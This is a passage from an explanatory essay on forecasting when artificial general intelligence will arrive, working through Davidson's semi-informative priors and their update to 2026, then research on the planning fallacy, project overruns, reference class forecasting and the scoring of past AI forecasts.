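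Davidson's central estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and he finds anything from 1% to 18% plausible. The estimate leaves out evidence from AI progress, such as chess computers and language models, so it is only a starting point. Davidson chose 2036 to allow a comparison with a 2016 forecast by Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, who gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

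### What goes wrong with Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving within the first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The excess optimism carries over to the rule's 20% chance of AGI by 2036, because the rule treats the lack of success so far as the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year, when it was already reasonable to doubt this in 1956, before any attempts had failed.

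The early figures also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. The chance of AGI within the first ten years is 91% with one-year trials, 99% with one-month trials and 83% with two-year trials.

Davidson's shorter account of the same work, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, compares this to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month. The common knowledge that buildings usually last for many years should count for far more than the building's age.

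### Four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose four things:

- The first-trial probability, 1/X, is the chance that the first trial succeeds. It measures how easy AGI looked before research began. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule sets it at 1.
- The start date determines which failures count.
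- The trial is the unit of effort, such as a calendar year or a fixed percentage increase in research or computing power.

With one virtual success, the forecaster reasons like someone who has already watched X imaginary trials, one of which succeeded. After n real failures they have one success in X + n trials, so the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(X + n). The chance that the first n trials all fail is

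(X − 1)/X × X/(X + 1) × … × (X + n − 2)/(X + n − 1) = (X − 1)/(X − 1 + n),

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. This is the curve for an unknown hazard rate from the previous section, with β = X − 1. It falls to one half after X − 1 trials, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 means a median of 299 years from the start of research.

After n failures, the chance of success within the next k trials is k/(X − 1 + n + k). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036, so the chance of success by then is 16/(X + 79). This is 20% for Laplace's X = 2, 9% for X = 100 and 4% for X = 300.

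If the first trial has a 1/X chance of success, then after n failures the next trial has a chance of 1/(X + n/v), where v is the number of virtual successes. Suppose someone starts at 1/100 a year and then sees a century of failure. Their estimate drops to 1/1100 if v is 0.1, and to 1/110 if v is 10. If the chance were 1% a year, a century of failure would have a probability of about 37%. Davidson finds that surprising enough to justify a drop below 1/110, but nowhere near enough to justify a drop to 1/1100. He prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1, which at X = 300 give probabilities of 3.6% and 4.2% for AGI by 2036.

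The start date also matters little when X is large. A traveller in an unfamiliar country who began by giving rain a 1/2 chance each day would give it 1/12 after ten dry days. A traveller who began at 1/50 would only move to 1/60, because they already expected dry days. Similarly, starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 12% to 19% at X = 50, but only from 4.2% to 4.8% at X = 300. Davidson considers 2000 because computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable around then.

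Someone could also argue for a very early start date, since people have been trying to automate their work for as long as societies have existed. Technology advanced so slowly in ancient times that those years shouldn't count as full trials, so Davidson weights each year by its technological progress. All the years before 1956 then add up to 139 trials, and the figure at X = 300 is 3.1%. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a full trial would cut the figure to 0.2%.

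### Choosing the first-trial probability

Most of the result depends on X, and nobody can measure it. Davidson looks for guidance in four reference classes.

| Reference class | What he infers about X | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Between 50 and 3,000, with 300 as a conservative estimate | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | At least 130 | Some |
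| Other transformative technologies that researchers are now working towards | At least 100, perhaps at least 300 | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 170 | Least |

For the first class, Davidson lists 11 achievements, with a median completion time of 75 years. Some took much less, and he notes that nobody knew about the strong nuclear force in 1930, yet physicists had built an atom bomb by 1945. The list contains only successes, so it makes research look quicker and more reliable than it is. To allow for this, he gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in the first century of research, which corresponds to X = 300. He would not go below 3% for the first century (X = 3,000) or above 50% for the first fifty years (X = 50).

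The second class has only two clear members, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Two in 10,000 years is a rate of 1 in 5,000 a year. Davidson instead assumes that such a development is more probable in years when technology advances faster, which raises the rate for the mid-twentieth century to between 1 in 130 and 1 in 40 a year. Since AGI is only one of the technologies that could transform society, its probability should be lower.

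The third class tests whether the method gives implausibly high probabilities when applied to other technologies. Davidson supposes that researchers in 2020 were working towards ten transformative technologies, each with the same first-trial probability as AGI. He thinks the expected number developed within a decade should be below 0.5, which rules out values of X much below 100.

The fourth class has the best data. AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. But Davidson doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem.

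Davidson chooses a range for X from 100 to 1,000, with 300 as his central value, and says that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. The central value equals the conservative estimate from the first class, so it depends heavily on how much to discount a list of successes. A list of goals that research fields set themselves, including those they never reached, would show how large that discount should be. He suggests compiling one as future work.

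### Counting researchers and computing power

Ten thousand people working on AI for a year are more likely to develop AGI than ten people are, so Davidson repeats the calculation with two other kinds of trial. In both, a trial is a fixed percentage increase in effort, because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude of how much AGI needs.

The number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014. If total AI research grew at that typical rate, there would be one trial a year and the probability would be the same as for calendar years. Davidson prefers to measure AI research by the number of peer-reviewed papers, which grew by 11% a year, so AI gets about two and a half trials a year. That makes 160 failures by the end of 2020 and another 40 trials by the end of 2036. At X = 300 the probability is 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%, twice the figure for calendar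 years.

Davidson measures computing power by the amount used to train the largest AI system so far. To compare it with research, he uses OpenAI's finding that, over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given performance in image recognition by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 halvings. Total research had roughly doubled in that time, so he treats five doublings of computing power as equivalent to one doubling of research. At 4.3% growth a year, research doubles in 16.5 years, so each doubling of computing power counts as 3.3 trials. With X = 300, this gives a 7% probability of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run then costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

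Davidson also anchors the forecast to biology. A human brain may perform about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years, and the nervous systems of all our ancestors may have performed 10⁴¹. Assuming AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run reaches the brain's total gives a 12% probability by 2036. Making the same assumption about evolution's total gives 17%. The evolution anchor gives the higher probability, despite requiring far more computation, because he starts its count only when a training run exceeds what a brain does in two weeks. That had happened shortly before 2020, so there were few failures to count. A fourth approach, which spreads most of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between two weeks of a brain and all of evolution, gives 22%. The average of the four approaches is about 15%.

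| Probability of AGI by 2036, from the end of 2020 | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researchers | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The low column uses X = 1,000 with slow growth in research and spending, and the high columns use X = 100 with fast growth.

### Averaging the rules

Davidson then combines the rules in a mixture. In the central version, each kind of trial has an initial weight of 30%, and the remaining 10% goes to AGI being impossible. He chooses these weights by intuition, as if it were 1956, and then updates them on the fact that nobody had built AGI by 2020. At X = 300, the probability of no AGI by 2020 was 82% under the calendar-year rule and 65% under the researcher rule, so the researcher rule loses weight. The weight on AGI being impossible rises from 10%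 to about 13%.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researchers | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight on a late start date | 0% | 15% | 80% |
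| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

AI's record of failure contributes very little to the low estimate. At X = 1,000, 64 failures reduce the yearly chance only from 1/1,000 to 1/1,064. Someone who cites this record to give AGI a 1% chance by 2036 must therefore have thought from the beginning that it would take many centuries. The record lowers optimistic estimates more. With a start date of 1956, it tends to keep the probability of AGI by 2036 below 15%, but Davidson finds that it can't by itself justify a probability below about 5%.

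### The same prior at the end of 2026

By the end of 2026 there have been 70 failures, and ten years remain until 2036. Since 70 + 10 equals 64 + 16, the denominator doesn't change, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is now 10/(X + 79). Each year without AGI has lowered the chance by one sixteenth of its original value.

| X | By 2036, from the end of 2020 | By 2036, from the end of 2026 | Within 16 years, from the end of 2026 | By 2100, from the end of 2026 |
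|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Laplace) | 19.8% | 12.3% | 18.4% | 51% |
| 100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 8.6% | 30% |
| 300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 4.2% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 6% |

As with Laplace's rule, the probability fell from 4.2% to 2.6% almost entirely because the deadline is closer, so the drop isn't a sign of growing doubt about AI. At X = 300, a forecaster who ignored the six new failures would get 10/373, or 2.7%, instead of 2.6%. To one decimal place, the chance of AGI within the next sixteen years is still 4.2%, as it was in 2020.

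The full mixture behaves similarly. Davidson calculated that ruling out AGI until 2025 would lower his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Repeating his calculation for the end of 2026, assuming research and computing power grow as he projected, gives 4% to 5%.

### Faster growth in computing power

The central estimate assumes that the largest training run in 2036 will cost $1 billion and that computing power will be 100 times cheaper than in 2020. The largest run in 2020, for the language model GPT-3, took about 3 × 10²³ operations and cost around $4.6 million. Together, the two assumptions mean that the computation used in the largest run will grow by a factor of about 22,000 in sixteen years, or 1.87 a year.

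Companies at first increased training compute much faster than that. Outside estimates are that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a level that steady growth by a factor of 1.87 a year would not have reached until 2027. That is also about twenty times the 10²⁴ operations of a human upbringing, so training compute is now well past the halfway point of Davidson's most optimistic biological anchor without having produced AGI.

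The compute version of Davidson's prior gives a higher probability only if fast growth in computing power continues, because growth that has already happened only adds failed trials. The calculation below starts from the end of 2026 and uses his conversion of computing power into trials, with X = 300.

| Growth in computing power | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1.87 times a year throughout, as he assumed | 5.5% |
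| 4 times a year to 2026, then 1.87 times | 5.3% |
| 4 times a year to 2036 | 11% |

The last row is hard to believe. Even if computing power keeps getting cheaper at the rate he projected, the cost of a training run would rise from $100 million in 2026 to about $6 trillion in 2036. In the middle row, the largest run in 2036 would cost about $100 billion, his most aggressive assumption, and the result is still close to 5%.

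### Objections

Davidson published the report with reviews by academics. In his reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, he answered at particular length the objection that research is not a series of independent trials with equal chances of success. Researchers build on earlier results, and nobody could have built AGI in 1957, even though the formula assigns that year some chance of success.

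Davidson agrees that the model is unrealistic but argues that a better one would give similar answers. Suppose AGI has two independent parts, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100, so that the chance of finishing both within a century is still about 25%. The chance that both are finished after n years is (n / (99 + n))². That is 15.4% by 2020 and 20.0% by 2036, so the probability of arrival between those dates, given no AGI by 2020, is (20.0 − 15.4)/84.6, or 5.4%. This compares with 4.2% in the single-part model and 6.9% with a hundred parts. Extra parts make success less likely in the early decades, so if the total probability for the century is fixed, success must be more likely in the later ones.

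This answer works only for someone who, like the hermit, has no idea how many parts remain. If three independent parts are definitely missing after 64 years of work on each, even Laplace's generous rule gives only a 20% × 20% × 20%, or 0.8%, chance of finding all three by 2036. The parts are unlikely to be independent, so 0.8% is too low, but the example shows how much a little knowledge of the research can change the result.

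Another complaint is that the "first trial" has no clear meaning, because AI research is continuous and didn't begin with a well-defined attempt that could have succeeded. Davidson replies that forecasters don't have to judge the first trial. They can choose the chance of success within the first fifty or hundred years and calculate X from it. The length of a trial then no longer matters. With monthly trials, a 25% chance in the first century requires X − 1 = 3,588, and the probability for 2036 is 192/(3,588 + 768 + 192), again 4.2%. A start in 1956 with X = 300 is also equivalent to a start at the end of 2026 with X = 370. A reader who objects to the idea of a first trial can therefore ask whether 1/370 would be a reasonable probability for 2027 if they knew nothing about present AI.

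The choice of reference classes is harder to defend. Reviewers proposed others, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. Davidson accepts that his choices are subjective and that others would reach different numbers. He argues that several weak arguments are better than none, and says he deliberately mixed classes that suggest high and low probabilities. That is fair, but raising X from 100 to 1,000 still cuts the probability for 2036 to a sixth.

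The classes are also too vague to reflect small changes in the definition of AGI, as Davidson admits. "Ambitious but feasible technology" fits a machine that matches an average office worker and one that matches every expert at the same cost as a human equally well. Survey medians for similar definitions can be decades apart, so this weakness matters more than he implies in his short discussion of it.

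Finally, the average doesn't show how much the results vary between rules. Most people would feel differently about betting on a coin known to be fair than on one with an unknown bias, even though both get 50% for heads. Suppose that preparing for AGI costs $1 million and that being unprepared costs $10 million if it comes by 2036. The expected loss from not preparing is $0.8 million at a probability of 8% and $1.8 million at 18%, so preparing is worthwhile only at the higher probability. Someone who maximises expected value needs only the average, but a more cautious planner may want to prepare because one reasonable set of inputs justifies it. A forecaster who uses this prior should therefore report the range of 1% to 18% along with the 8% average.

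### How much of the prior survives direct evidence?

Davidson advises readers to rely less on his prior the more they trust direct evidence about AI. In 2021 he expected some of that evidence to lower the probability for the next few years, because AI was far from matching people at tasks such as writing a novel, running a company or doing scientific research. That correction is much weaker in 2026, and the evidence now mostly raises the probability.

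At the end of 2026, the calendar-year rule with X = 300 puts 83% of the probability after 2100. If AGI were that far off, AI as capable as today's would be surprising. The rough calculation below updates on this evidence using invented likelihoods, and only their ratios matter.

| AGI arrives | Prior | Chance of seeing today's AI | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 2.6% | 100% | 2.6% | 19% |
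| 2037–2100 | 14.1% | 50% | 7.0% | 51% |
| After 2100 | 83.3% | 5% | 4.2% | 30% |

The probability of AGI by 2036 rises sevenfold. With likelihoods of 20% and 1% in the last two rows, it would rise to 42%. The choice of X now matters less. With the likelihoods in the table, the posteriors for 2036 are 26% at X = 100 and 11% at X = 1,000, which differ by a factor of just over two, down from six. The prior still has some influence, but a forecaster's time is better spent estimating how surprising today's AI would be if AGI were a century away.

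The calendar-year rule is the safest one to use here. The other two rules already give higher probabilities because research and computing power have grown, and that growth happened partly because AI was impressing investors. Using either of those rules and then updating on AI's abilities would count some of the same evidence twice.

The prior is more useful for scenarios in which present AI provides little evidence about the date. In the three-scenario worked example, the forecaster gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 and an 85% chance by 2100 if it needs new ideas. Starting from the end of 2026, Davidson's calendar-year rule gives 6% and 30%, even at X = 100. Using those figures for that scenario would move the forecaster's overall median from the start of 2038 to the late 2060s.

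That probably goes too far, because more people than ever are looking for new ideas and AI is starting to help them. But the forecaster's hazard rate in that scenario climbs to about 4% a year, while the rule gives 0.6% for 2027. The forecaster needs a reason to think the missing ideas will arrive about seven times as fast as the record of earlier research suggests.

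## How far projects overrun their schedules, and why

Davidson's reference classes show how long research has taken. People who expect AGI to come later than forecast often appeal instead to how much longer projects take than their planners predicted. Late projects are an old problem. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) cites a Mesopotamian contract of 487 BC under which a builder owed his client four shekels if he had not finished repairing a house by an agreed day.

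The overrun factor is the actual duration divided by the predicted duration. A project planned for 20 months that takes 30 has an overrun factor of 1.5, or an overrun of 50%.

### What counts as the planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Department of Defense, that scientists and writers underestimate how long their projects will take, even after missing many earlier schedules. They called this the planning fallacy. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) defines it as being confident that one's own project will go as planned while knowing that most similar projects have run late.

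The planning fallacy requires both beliefs, so a late project doesn't prove that its planner committed it. A first-time builder who underestimates the time because he has no idea how long houses take hasn't committed it. *Backward planning*, a paper on how people predict completion times, likewise treats the planning fallacy as one form of underestimation.

The fallacy also differs from general optimism, because people who commit it are pessimistic about projects in general and optimistic only about their current one. According to Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, optimism as a personality trait has little or no relation to optimistic time predictions.

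A project can run late even when its planner made no error of judgement. A contractor who privately expects a job to take twenty months may deliberately promise twelve to win it. Bad luck can also make a project late. A perfectly calibrated planner who always states the median duration will still finish late half the time, so only a pattern across many projects can reveal a bias.

Kahneman had seen the fallacy in his own team, which was writing a course on decision-making for Israeli high schools in the 1970s. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how much longer the work would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. He also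 rated Kahneman's team as slightly below average. Yet his own estimate had been about as short as everyone else's. The team carried on and took another eight years to finish.

Kahneman and Tversky blame such mistakes on the inside view, which they call the internal approach. Each possible mishap looks unlikely, so planners ignore it. But if ten independent mishaps each have a 10% chance of delaying a building, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Adding slack seldom solves the problem, because planners stay too close to their original figure. Kahneman and Tversky recommend the outside view instead.

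### Predicted and actual dates

Buehler and colleagues ran five studies with students. In the first, 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses predicted when they would submit them. Their best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but the theses took an average of 55.5. The students' predictions averaged 27.4 days if everything went as well as it possibly could, and 48.6 days if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. Only 48.7% of the students finished by their own worst-case date. The averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later.

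| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Overrun factor | Finished by predicted date | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.6 | 30% | – |
| School project | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.8 | 37% | 74% |
| Task outside school | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 43% | 70% |
| School project, thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 44% | 84% |
| Computer assignment | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 29% | – |

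The confidence column gives the students' own probability of finishing by the predicted date. *Planning Fallacy*, a post on LessWrong, reports a starker result from a 1995 study by the same psychologists. Students named dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing an academic project. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date.

The thesis predictions still had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so students who expected to take longer generally did. A forecaster who knew the typical overrun could have corrected the predicted dates and kept most of the information in them.

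All these figures measure the days until a task was finished, not the hours of work it took. A student may start a one-hour assignment late and miss the predicted date without having misjudged the work. Deadlines strongly influenced when students finished. In the second study, students with a deadline for their school project had 12.9 days on average. They expected to finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0.

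### Outside observers

In the last study, 123 other students each predicted when another student would finish the computer assignment. These observers knew the student's deadline and the date the student had predicted. Some also saw the student's plans, some saw how close to deadlines the student usually finished, and some saw both.

The observers predicted an average of 8.5 days, 1.7 more than the 6.8 the students took. The students themselves had predicted 5.5 days, which was 1.3 too few. Even the observers who saw the plans but not the track record predicted 8.0 days. Observers may have predicted longer times partly because they thought about obstacles, which they mentioned about four times as often as the students did.

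The track records were also misleading in this case, because students remembered finishing similar work about a day before the deadline but finished this assignment nearly four days before it. Buehler and colleagues therefore don't expect observers to always be too pessimistic. If a task takes longer than earlier ones did, observers who rely on the record will probably predict too early a date.

### Where the effect shrinks or reverses

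Across all the tasks and projects that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed, predictions were too short about as often as they were too long. The average error, in either direction, was 20–30%. In software development, people predicted small tasks without bias or overestimated them, while projects of at least 100 working hours had a median overrun of about 20%. When underestimating the time has unpleasant consequences, such as angry customers waiting for their food, people tend to overestimate it.

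*From Origami to Software Development* (2012), an earlier review by Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, found that underestimation was more common than overestimation in engineering and management research but not in psychology. It also warned that the tendency to overestimate small tasks and underestimate large ones may partly be a statistical artefact. Suppose someone predicts 10 hours for every task, and a third of the tasks take 5 hours, a third 10 and a third 15. The predictions are right on average, but a researcher who sorts the tasks by actual duration will find that the person overestimated the small tasks by 5 hours and underestimated the large ones by 5. Sorting by predicted duration would avoid this.

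Some apparent overruns arise because nobody has said what the estimate means. If it assumes that nothing will go wrong, any problem can make the project overrun. Jørgensen asked software developers to estimate how long a programming task would take, and then asked what kind of estimate they had given. 37% said it was the time needed if nothing went wrong, 27% the most likely time, 5% the median, and 9% a cautious figure that would very probably be enough. The other 22% didn't know.

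Even the most likely time is usually too short, because durations are skewed to the right, as forecasts of AGI's arrival are. In Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's example of a drive to work, the most likely time is 30 minutes, the median about 37 and the mean about 40. A driver who always allows 30 minutes arrives on time on only about 30% of days.

### Competing explanations

The evidence that planners neglect past cases comes mainly from the study in which students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish. On average, 71% of their thoughts concerned plans for the project, 7% past experience and 3% possible problems. Students who mentioned the past were no more likely to finish on time, but this is weak evidence because so few mentioned it.

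Students also discounted the past delays they remembered. They blamed temporary, specific causes more for their own late projects than for a friend's. Someone who blames last month's delay on a family visit will see no reason to expect another delay.

Buehler and colleagues divided 123 students with a computer assignment into three groups to test whether recalling past work could correct the bias. The first group only predicted when they would finish. The second group first recalled how close to deadlines they had finished similar work. The third group also calculated the date their usual habits implied and described how they might come to finish then. On average, the groups underestimated by 1.3, 1.0 and 0.1 days, respectively. Recalling the past barely helped unless students connected it with the present task. Even making that connection didn't bring individual predictions closer, since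 the average error, ignoring its direction, was about two days in every group.

Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie proposed in 2005 that people do use their memories, but remember past tasks as shorter than they were. On this view, planners need written records rather than reminders to think about the past. The computer assignment tests this theory poorly, because students recalled how close to the deadline they had finished, not how long the work had taken. Both explanations can be true, since planners may consult their memories too little and also underestimate how long past tasks took.

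Incentives clearly matter for some projects. Promoters of a railway or stadium may understate its cost and duration to get it approved, and Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has long argued that many do. But the students had nothing to gain from a false date, and in one study, those who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the others. A sincere wish to finish quickly can also make predictions too optimistic, because, as Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report, it often shortens the prediction by more than it shortens the work.

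Selection can produce overruns even when nobody is biased or dishonest. Suppose five contractors estimate a job that will take 100 weeks. Their estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 20 weeks. The lowest estimate will average about 77 weeks, so a client who always chooses the lowest will see overruns of about 30%. Selection can also happen without competition. A couple may repaint their kitchen if they think it will take a weekend but not if they expect it to take three weeks, so the pessimistic predictions never enter the record.

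The best-supported explanation for the student results is that the students neglected past cases, and professional planners probably do too. When clients choose from competing bids, at least part of the overrun must come from selecting bids with short schedules. A client should therefore lengthen the winning bid's schedule even if every bidder is well calibrated, but the same correction would make a well-calibrated forecast less accurate if nobody had chosen it for being short.

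### Schedules and costs of large projects

Buehler and colleagues open their paper with famous disasters, which are easy to express as overrun factors.

| Project | Year of the estimate | Due | Finished | Overrun factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway across Canada | 1871 | 1881 | 1885 | 1.4 |
| Sydney Opera House | 1957 | 1963 | 1973 | 2.7 |
| Roof of Montreal's Olympic stadium | 1969 | 1976 | 1989 | 2.9 |

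These projects are famous because they went wrong, so they aren't evidence of how large a typical overrun is. They do show that a project's cost can overrun by much more than its schedule. The Sydney Opera House took 2.7 times as long as planned but cost about 15 times as much, $102 million instead of $7 million. The expected cost of the Channel Tunnel roughly doubled, from £4.9 billion to at least £10 billion, while its opening slipped by only 11 months.

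The Olympics are an extreme example of projects that go over budget but finish on time, because their opening date is fixed. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite Flyvbjerg's finding that costs exceeded predictions by an average of 252% for the Summer Games and 135% for the Winter Games. Organisers who can't move the date pay for extra workers or cut the plans, so these percentages don't measure lateness.

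Much of Flyvbjerg's best-known work concerns costs. In 2002 he and his colleagues reported on 258 transport projects, with average cost overruns of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads. In 2014 he and his colleagues reported both cost and schedule overruns for 245 large dams. On average, the dams cost 96% more than estimated but took only 44% longer.

Comparable data on research are scarce, partly because much research has no schedule to overrun. NASA once planned to launch the James Webb Space Telescope in 2007, but it launched at the end of 2021. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a fifteen-year plan and finished in 2003, two years early. Part of the difference is probably that the telescope had to work the first time, in a place where no crew could repair it, whereas sequencing became faster and cheaper during the project. Two cases can't establish whether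 research projects usually finish late.

### Why the mean overrun can mislead

Imagine ten finished projects with these overrun factors:

0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.5, 6.0.

The mean ratio of actual to planned time is 1.83, higher than the ratios for eight of the ten projects. Leaving out the worst project lowers the mean to 1.37. If that project had taken 20 times as long as planned instead of six, the mean would have been 3.23, but the median would still be 1.25. A headline such as "projects overrun by 83% on average" would therefore mostly reflect one project.

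Collecting more data doesn't always solve the problem. If the overrun factor follows a power-law distribution, the probability that it exceeds x is x^(−α), for x of at least 1. The median is 2^(1/α). The mean is α / (α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise.

| α | Median factor | Mean factor | Chance of taking over 10 times as long as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.5 | 0.1% |
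| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 1% |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 6 | 6% |
| 1 | 2 | Infinite | 10% |

As α falls from 2 to 1.2, the median rises by about a quarter while the mean triples. When α is close to 1, the average of even a large sample depends on whether it includes a few extreme cases. A typical sample includes too few of them, so its average is too low.

In 2022 Flyvbjerg and colleagues reported that the cost overruns of 5,392 IT projects followed a power law. They suggested this was because the parts of an IT system depend on one another so closely that a fault in one can cause a chain of faults in others. Schedule overruns may have a thinner tail than cost overruns, since a client can cancel a project that is hopelessly late. But cancelled projects have no completion date, and leaving them out understates how late projects run.

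A power law also implies that the longer a project has overrun, the longer its remaining delay is likely to be. The chance that a late project will end up taking at least twice as long as it already has is 2^(−α), however late it is. With α = 1, that chance is 50%, as in Gott's heuristic.

### The dispute over Flyvbjerg's samples

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction, sharply criticized Flyvbjerg's transport results in 2018. They objected that his sample was not random, since it contained the projects for which he could get data. They also objected that he measures overruns from the estimate available when the authorities decide to build, which is often years before anyone signs a contract. Overruns measured from the contract price are usually much smaller. The client may have added stations or lanes between the decision and the contract, and the critics don't think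 a price rise for a larger project shows that the first estimate was dishonest or deluded.

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors replied that the right baseline depends on the question. Politicians approve a project based on the early estimate, so that is the figure to test when judging their decision. They also argued that changes of scope and difficult ground are so common that a sound forecast would allow for them.

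The reply is convincing about the baseline but doesn't establish what causes the overruns. A forecaster can still use overruns measured from early estimates to correct other early estimates, without knowing whether bias, deceit or added lanes caused them. Applying the same correction to a contractor's schedule would add far too much time. The complaint about sampling is harder to answer, because authorities with good records may manage their projects differently from other authorities.

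### Reference class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction in five steps, which became the basis of reference class forecasting:

1. Choose a class of similar past cases.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class, including its average.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the present case.
4. Judge how well such estimates predict outcomes, as a correlation ρ between 0 and 1.
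5. Move the estimate towards the class average, so that the result is the class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average).

For step 4, they suggest asking how often the expert could correctly say which of two cases would turn out higher. If the expert would be right a fraction q of the time, 2q − 1 is a rough substitute for ρ. Suppose a planner expects a project to take 12 months, similar projects took 30 months on average, and the planner could correctly pick the longer of two projects 80% of the time. Then ρ is about 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 30 + 0.6 × (12 − 30), or 19.2 months.

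A simpler version, which Flyvbjerg developed for public works, applies past overruns directly to the plan. With the ten factors above, a 20-month plan has a corrected median of 20 × 1.25, or 25 months. A planner who wants an 80% chance of finishing on time would use the eighth factor, 1.8, and allow 36 months. Unlike the five-step correction, this version needs records of what planners predicted as well as how long the work took.

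Choosing a reference class means balancing its size against the similarity of its members. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher predicting a book's sales could compare it with all hardback novels, which are numerous but varied, or with the author's earlier books, which are more similar but few. The new book may also sell better or worse than any of the earlier ones. Comparing percentage overruns lets forecasters group projects that otherwise have little in common, since they share the causes of unrealistic planning.

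The LessWrong post *Planning Fallacy* recommends the blunter method of asking how long similar projects took and ignoring whatever is special about the present one. For the students' computer assignment, this would have been less accurate than their own predictions, which were 1.3 days too early. Their usual habits implied finishing after about nine days, over two days later than they actually did. The five-step correction is safer because it keeps some of the information in the planner's estimate.

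Kahneman and Tversky said in 1977 that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. The later evidence is encouraging but limited. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite a Norwegian evaluation of projects whose planners based the plan on a duration or cost that had a 50% chance of being enough, and the budget on one that had an 85% chance. Forecasts became more realistic. The evaluation left out projects that failed completely, but the improvement seemed to remain after an adjustment for this.

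Time predictions can become more accurate without better forecasting, because people can change the work to fit the prediction. One company paid its project leaders a bonus for accurate time predictions. The next year, accuracy rose sharply but productivity fell, because the leaders had predicted durations they were almost certain not to exceed and then used up the spare time. A fair test of reference class forecasting would have to hide the corrected dates from the people doing the work.

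The method also has few past cases to draw on when a problem is essentially unique. Kahneman and Tversky's own example is predicting when someone will find an effective cure for leukaemia, which is much like predicting when AGI will arrive. They thought an expert would have to rely on the details of the case alone. Data on past overruns can help only if someone has made a plan with a completion date that the overrun factor can adjust.

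## How past forecasts about AI have turned out

Many people who predicted AGI named a year or a probability, and some of those years have passed. The more probability a forecast gave to years that passed without AGI, the worse it has done. There are few schedule overruns to measure, because hardly anyone who predicted AGI drew up a schedule.

### Scoring a forecast before AGI arrives

Suppose a forecaster who expects AGI soon gave it a 33% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and one who expects it later gave it 5%. If the year ends without AGI, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a probability of 67%, and the second 95%. These probabilities are the likelihoods of the two forecasts. Many people will call the first forecaster wrong, even though that forecaster thought AGI was twice as likely not to arrive by then as to arrive.

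The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect score is zero, and worse forecasts have more negative scores, down to minus infinity for giving 0% to something that then happens. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

The early forecaster scores ln 0.67 = −0.40 and the late one ln 0.95 = −0.05. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.67, or 1.42, so someone who had trusted both equally should now give the late forecaster 59% of the weight and the early one 41%. Because AGI arrives only once, its arrival can't provide the nine independent questions with the same result that would be needed to push the ratio above 20 to 1.

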